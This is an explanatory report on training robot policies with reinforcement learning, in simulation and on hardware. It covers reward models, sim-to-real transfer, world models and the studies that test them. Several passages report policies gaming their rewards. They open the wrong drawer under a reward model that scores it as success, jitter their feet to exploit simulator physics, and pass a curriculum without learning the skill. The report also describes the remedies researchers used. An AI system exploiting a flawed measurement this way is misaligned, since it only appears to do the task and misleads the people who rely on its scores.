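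The person also has to decide in advance which mistakes to look for, and the starting policy has to make them often enough to appear in the sample. If a policy makes a certain mistake once in 100 attempts, a sample of 120 attempts has a 30% chance of missing it. A mistake that the policy learns only during training will not be in the sample.

### Repairing the reward

A warning does not provide a better reward. Gentler training only slows the change, since wrong-drawer failures were already rising at the first checkpoint the team evaluated. Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction made the ranking worse, because Robometer's scores barely differ between the drawers.

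A classifier for this one task worked better than Robometer. *CriticHack* trained it on 384 simulator-labelled attempts, most of them by policies that had already had some RL. Starting from a different drawer policy, RL with the classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. From the same starting policy, Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Multiplying the two rewards was no better than using the classifier alone.

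As with active queries, the classifier learned from situations that policies had reached. On a real robot, a person would have to supply the labels. At half a minute per video, 384 labels would take just over three hours, and the person would have to repeat the work for each new task.

The team's other fix needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position. It leaves the robot and the named object where they were, renders the images again and passes them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction did not name, the new images show that drawer closed.

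With this re-rendered reward, wrong-drawer failures received an average reward of 0.19 before training, below the overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted no increase in these failures. Training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's own measurement. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help.

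A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre. Training under the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

The re-rendered reward requires a list of the objects that the instruction does not name, their exact positions throughout the attempt, and a realistic image of the scene with those objects returned to their starting positions. A simulator provides the positions and the images. A robot practising in a real kitchen would need to track every drawer and cup and reconstruct what the camera would have seen if they had stayed in place. *CriticHack* trained with the re-rendered reward in simulation and used the real robot only for the final test.

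## Whether simulation can take over the practice

A simulator seems to remove all three problems of practice on hardware. It can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, a fall breaks nothing, and the program has access to the exact position of every object, so it can check success without a camera.

Simulation saves a lot of time even on modest equipment. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on a laptop with one graphics processor, running 2,048 copies of the robot to collect about 660 million steps in 14 hours. One physical robot taking 50 steps a second would need five months of continuous running to collect as many.

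Exact knowledge of the simulated world also helps the policy learn. Course slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common two-stage method for walking. A "teacher" policy first learns by RL with access to quantities such as ground contact and terrain. A "student" then learns to imitate the teacher using only joint angles and balance sensors, which the physical robot also has. In a one-stage variant, only the value function receives the hidden quantities. The robot doesn't need the value function after training, so the policy still has all its inputs when it moves to hardware.

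### How randomisation made simulation work for walking

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the sim-to-real gap as a mismatch between two functions. If x is the current state and u the command to the motors, the next state is

f_sim(x, u, e) in simulation and f_real(x, u) in reality

where e stands for the simulator's settings, such as the mass of each part. Engineers can narrow the gap by measuring these settings. For the Open Ant, the small four-legged robot, Lupu and colleagues pressed a leg against a kitchen scale to find the stiffness of its joints, and tilted a plate of the floor material to find its friction. But measurements contain errors, and a simulator may leave out an effect altogether. The Open Ant's simulator still lacks a short delay that the team found in the cheaper motors.

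Domain randomisation makes the policy less dependent on exact measurements. Each simulated robot gets its own settings, drawn at random from a range, and one policy learns to control them all:

J_random(π) = E[ J(π, e) ], averaged over e

If the physical robot behaves like one of the simulated robots in that range, the policy has in effect already practised on it. A policy that can walk on floors with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0 will cope with a real floor at 0.6, even if nobody has measured the floor's friction.

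*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robot company Figure, describes training a humanoid this way. Thousands of virtual robots with different physical properties walked on varied terrain and had to recover from trips, slips and shoves. A few hours of computing produced years of simulated experience, and the resulting network ran on ten physical robots without further training. Besides randomisation, the transfer relied on a fast controller on each robot that corrected the motors' torque about a thousand times a second. Figure does not say how often the robots fell.

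Randomisation can reduce performance, since one policy has to suit every setting:

max over π of E[ J(π, e) ] ≤ E[ max over π of J(π, e) ]

The right-hand side allows a different specialized policy for each setting. Training one policy across a very wide range of settings can therefore produce a cautious gait that is not ideal for any floor. A policy that receives its recent sensor readings can recover some of the lost performance, for example by taking shorter steps after a slip.

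Walking suits this approach unusually well because the robot mostly touches the ground, it can walk without cameras, and the same model of its body works for every floor. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the strategy worked for Figure's walking but works less well for many other tasks.

### The argument for simulating real scenes

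Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that simulation will win for those other tasks too, because robots will follow the same path as large language models. Language models first learned to imitate text. This made them confidently wrong, because a confident guess looks more like a correct answer than "I don't know" does. RL on problems with checkable answers greatly reduced this fault and now uses most of the training compute.

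Vedder thinks robots are still at the imitation stage and will need RL, because people cannot keep correcting them on every new task until they become reliable. Vedder is highly confident that the winning method will be to build conventional physics simulations from real scenes, train a policy in them and transfer it back to the robot.

Companies are already working on moving this practice into simulation. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announces that World Labs has acquired SceniX, whose software turns one physical task into many simulated variations for training and testing. The announcement gives no success rates.

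The comparison with language models supports RL more strongly than it supports simulation. A language model that learns to write programs can run them during training just as a user would later, so its practice is almost the same as real use. But a robot trained in simulation practices on a model of a drawer, which may behave differently from a real one.

Humanoid trains its policies on real robots for this reason. The policies learn with the same motors and contacts they will have at work, so the company sees no gap to close between training and deployment. It also wants robots to keep learning at customers' sites, where the same training program would turn supervisors' interventions into rewards.

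However, practice on hardware closes the gap only for the place where the robot practises, and a customer's building has different lighting, objects and floors. Humanoid therefore depends on being able to continue training after delivery.

Humanoid develops its training methods in simulation, where its policies routinely reach 100% success in copies of its real workplaces. Its simulated learning curves match its real ones, which suggests that simulation can predict how fast a method learns. The match does not show that a policy trained in simulation would work on the robot, because two policies can improve at the same rate and still each fail in the other's environment.

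### Contact, soft objects and new scenes

Small errors matter much more when a robot touches things. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) reports tests of a policy that learned to pick up objects in a simulator with domain randomisation. When the real table was 6 mm higher than normal, the policy triggered a safety stop in 53.3% of trials with a rigid gripper and lifted the object in 36.7%. With a flexible gripper, it triggered a stop in 16.7% and lifted the object in 63.3%.

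The flexible gripper yields on contact, as a compliant arm does, so the simulator's errors did less harm even though the simulator was no more accurate. The test does not prove that practice on hardware would have worked better, because a policy trained on a real table of fixed height might also have struggled when the height changed.

Soft objects are harder still, because their shape can change in many ways. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *SimLauncher* that deformable objects, very fast movements and high-precision tasks are hard to simulate. These closely resemble the tasks on which HIL-SERL most outperformed imitation, such as threading a timing belt, whipping out a Jenga block and inserting a memory card.

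Every new scene also needs a model. For two of their three tasks, Wu and colleagues reconstructed the robot and the objects with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, coloured blobs. They then ran the same movements in the simulator and on the robot, compared the paths and adjusted the simulator's settings. The objects and background stayed the same throughout, and a different task would need another model.

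AI agents may make simulated training much cheaper to set up. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and collaborators in which coding agents set up simulations and write reward functions without human demonstrations. If an arm fails to drop a syringe into a disposal box, an agent can change the shape of the box or rewrite the reward. But the policy then learns from the agent's assumptions about friction and sensor noise, which O'Shei says engineers still have to test on hardware.

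The time that simulation saves also depends on how long real practice would take. The Open Ant learns to walk in about an hour on its own hardware. Building a simulator to train a single policy for a robust robot may take longer than the practice it replaces. Simulation is far more practical for comparing many versions of an algorithm. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of 13 hours of robot time, or more than three years in total. Before one of their hardware experiments, they used simulation to compare 100 combinations of settings with ten random seeds each.

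### Simulator errors become loopholes

In early experiments with the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues found that policies earned high rewards by rapidly jittering the robot's feet. The jitter moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one. The reward correctly measured progress, so the policies were exploiting the simulator's physics rather than the reward function.

The return in simulation can be written as the real return plus an error:

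J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + b(π)

Training in simulation maximises simulated performance, so it tends to select policies that perform much better in simulation than in reality. Suppose an ordinary gait moves at 15 cm/s in both, while a jitter moves at 20 cm/s in simulation and 0 in reality. Training will select the jitter. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, helps if the jitter fails under some of those settings, but not if every simulated floor has the same faulty contact model.

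Lupu and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the softness and damping of the simulated contacts. They tested the fix by shaking the legs at high frequency to see whether the robot still slid. They later ran ten policies from simulation on the real robot for ten minutes each. All ten walked in the right direction, even without domain randomisation, but the policy that performed best in simulation ranked only sixth on the real robot.

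### When every check is a stand-in

A simulation project relies on other stand-ins besides the reward. Bora describes four layers at which a measurement can report success while the robot lacks the skill, and calls this proxy divergence. The examples come from the training of one simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall:

| Layer | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The robot crept forward when told to stand still | Add a cost proportional to its speed |
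| Curriculum (the rule for moving to harder exercises) | The robot passed every level of a leg-lifting exercise without learning to lift its leg | Check the largest error and whether the foot leaves the ground |
| Measurement | A weak push seemed more dangerous than a strong one | Push each robot at a random moment |
| Reference (the movement to copy) | The planned leg lift would have tipped the robot over | Correct the movement before training |

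The creeping came from the shape of the reward. For a robot that should stand still, the reward was exp(−v²/0.25), where v is its speed in metres per second. This curve is flat at the top, so drifting at 0.2 m/s still earned 85% of the maximum. If stepping forward made balancing even slightly easier, the robot gained more reward than it lost. Adding a penalty proportional to speed, which discourages even the slowest drift, cut the speed to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

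The curriculum failed because it relied on average error. The robot moved on to a larger leg lift whenever its mean error, over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The hip that should have lifted the leg was off by 1.03 radians, but if it was off for 30% of the movement, it added only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians to the mean. The rule never held the robot back, which was a sign that it was not testing anything.

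In the push test, 88% of the robots fell after a push of 0.5 m/s from one side, but only 50% fell after a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side. All the robots had started together, so each push reached them at the same point in their stride. Adding more robots would have reduced the random error but not the bias from this shared timing. When the timing was random, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily from 3% for the weakest push to 47% for the strongest.

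The planned leg lift placed the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting position and the exploration, but none produced a stable lift. Leaning the supporting leg by about 20 degrees solved the problem.

Only some of these cases are reward hacking. The push test produced a wrong result without any training against it. Most of the mistakes could also happen on hardware, but an engineer watching one physical robot would probably notice that its foot never left the floor. With 2,048 simulated robots, engineers depend on summary figures. Bora's evidence comes from a single training run, with no test on a physical robot.

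Simulation also postpones harm. Bora's humanoid fell in 94% of episodes at the start of training, which would have quickly wrecked a real 69 kg machine. The finished policy falls much less often, but it still makes its first real contact on the day of transfer, as the safety stops in Hughes's tests show. The robot therefore needs the same force limits and stop functions as one that learns on hardware.

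### Practice inside a learned world model

Engineers can train a model to predict what the robot's cameras will show after a given action, instead of programming the physics by hand. This kind of model, called a world model, can learn from recordings how cloth folds, for example.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, used one to improve a VLA on a two-armed robot. The world model starts from a recorded real scene and predicts the images that would follow a proposed sequence of H actions. A value model, V, then scores how close each image is to success. The advantage of the sequence is the average predicted score minus the current score:

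A = (1/H) Σ V(predicted image k) − V(current image)

If the current image scores 0.40 and the predicted images average 0.46, the advantage is +0.06. The policy learns from these advantages much as it does in RECAP. Prediction errors build up, so the program predicts at most two sequences in a row before it returns to a recorded scene.

The researchers tested the policies on the real robot:

| Task | Demonstrations only | With human corrections (DAgger) | RECAP on recorded data | RISE |
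|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks from a moving belt | 35% | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| Packing clothes into a backpack and zipping it | 30% | 50% | 40% | 85% |
| Closing a box | 35% | 40% | 60% | 95% |

The backpack result is important because conventional simulators handle soft objects poorly. But in this comparison RECAP learned only from recorded data, whereas Amin and colleagues had their robots practise again after each update. The comparison therefore does not show that imagined practice works better than more real practice.

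RISE also needs plenty of real data. On the brick task, the success rate was 50% when recorded data made up 60% of each training batch, but 5% when it made up 10%. RISE replaces much of the robot time with computing. Preparing the world model and the value model for one task took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors, after a week of general training on 16. Yang and colleagues warn that the world model can still predict physically impossible events in situations that are rare in its data.

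A world model can also let a policy make its dangerous mistakes in predicted rollouts instead of on the real robot. In *SafeDojo* (2026), a success classifier evaluates the predicted images, and a second small network estimates the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle. Training uses a primal-dual method, so the policy may exceed its collision limit early on, but only in these rollouts.

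The collision examples came from a conventional simulator, and only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task came from the real robot. In simulation, the policy completed 53.25% of attempts without touching an obstacle, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method. When the obstacles stood in new places, the lead shrank to 0.12 percentage points (49.62% against 49.50%). On five real tasks, the robot succeeded in 76% of attempts on average, and in 70% it succeeded without a collision.

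The collision network's labels record only whether contact occurred, so it cannot distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. *SafeDojo* also acknowledges that staying within the limit in imagination does not show that the real robot will do so.

### Simulated pretraining, then real practice

Wu and colleagues use simulation only to give real practice a better start. They first train a policy in the simulated copy of the scene. The real robot then practises with RLPD, the method behind HIL-SERL, and half of each training batch comes from that policy's successful attempts, some recorded in simulation and some on the robot. At each step, the simulation-trained policy and the new one each propose an action, and the robot usually takes the one with the higher Q-value.

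The robot reached 100% success on all three tasks:

| Task | Real practice | Simulated start | RLPD with 20 human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a banana on a scale | 38 minutes | 100% | 20% |
| Putting bread into a toaster | 42 minutes | 100% | 47% |
| Grasping a can with a robotic hand | 20 minutes | 100% | 65% |

The researchers repeated the training three times and tested each policy in 20 trials. They tested the comparison method when their own method first reached 100%, so the comparison method might have caught up later. The practice times don't include the time spent building the simulations. A person reset the scene and judged success throughout.

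More simulated demonstrations partly made up for the simulator's errors. On the banana task, a policy that copied 20 simulated demonstrations succeeded on the real robot 45% of the time, compared with 65% for one that copied 20 human demonstrations. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, success rose to 75%. Practice on the real robot then removed the remaining failures. Without recordings from the real robot, the Q-function undervalued real experience and learning slowed down.

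### Training on simulated and real data together

A policy can also practise only in simulation while it keeps copying real demonstrations. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, minimise

L = L_RL + β L_copy

L_RL improves the policy's results in simulation, L_copy penalises it for departing from the real demonstrations, and β sets the balance between them. Each task used 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, and the real robot did not practise.

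The researchers tested two VLAs on picking and placing, pushing a cube, and opening and closing a drawer. These are the average success rates on the real robot:

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Copying real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| Adding RL in simulation | 64.0% | 66.1% |

RL in simulation added about 20 percentage points or more to success rates. But when π0.5 trained for picking and placing without real data, it succeeded only 6.3% of the time. Heavy randomisation of the table and background textures raised this to 10.9%. This contrasts sharply with Figure's walking robots, probably because π0.5 depends on camera images and the simulated images were not very realistic. The simulator also handled only rigid objects. π0.5 still pushed the cube correctly in only 18.3% of trials.

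### Which tasks each side has evidence for

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from walking. Figure's robots learned to walk without practicing on hardware, and a heavy humanoid could hardly learn to walk through repeated falls. A robot as robust as the Open Ant can also learn by practicing on hardware.

The evidence is stronger for hardware practice than for simulation in precise insertion, flexible parts and fast contact, where HIL-SERL reached 100% success on its original tasks. It is also stronger for raising an already capable policy to a high success rate, as with Humanoid's storage boxes. Joint training by Shi and colleagues reached about 65% on simpler tasks, but with far less robot time.

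For grasping and placing rigid objects, the best results came from training a competent first policy in simulation and then correcting it with real practice. The best approach for soft objects is less clear. Robots have learned to fold towels and laundry by practising on real hardware, while a robot trained with RISE packed a backpack after practising in a learned model that depended on real recordings.

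None of these studies tests Vedder's prediction directly. A fair test would give simulation and hardware the same task and the same budget, counting the hours spent building the simulator, and repeat the comparison on many new scenes. Simulation's advantage should grow with each new task if AI agents can build accurate scenes with little effort. But if every scene still needs careful measurement of its contacts, an hour or two of real practice will often take less work.
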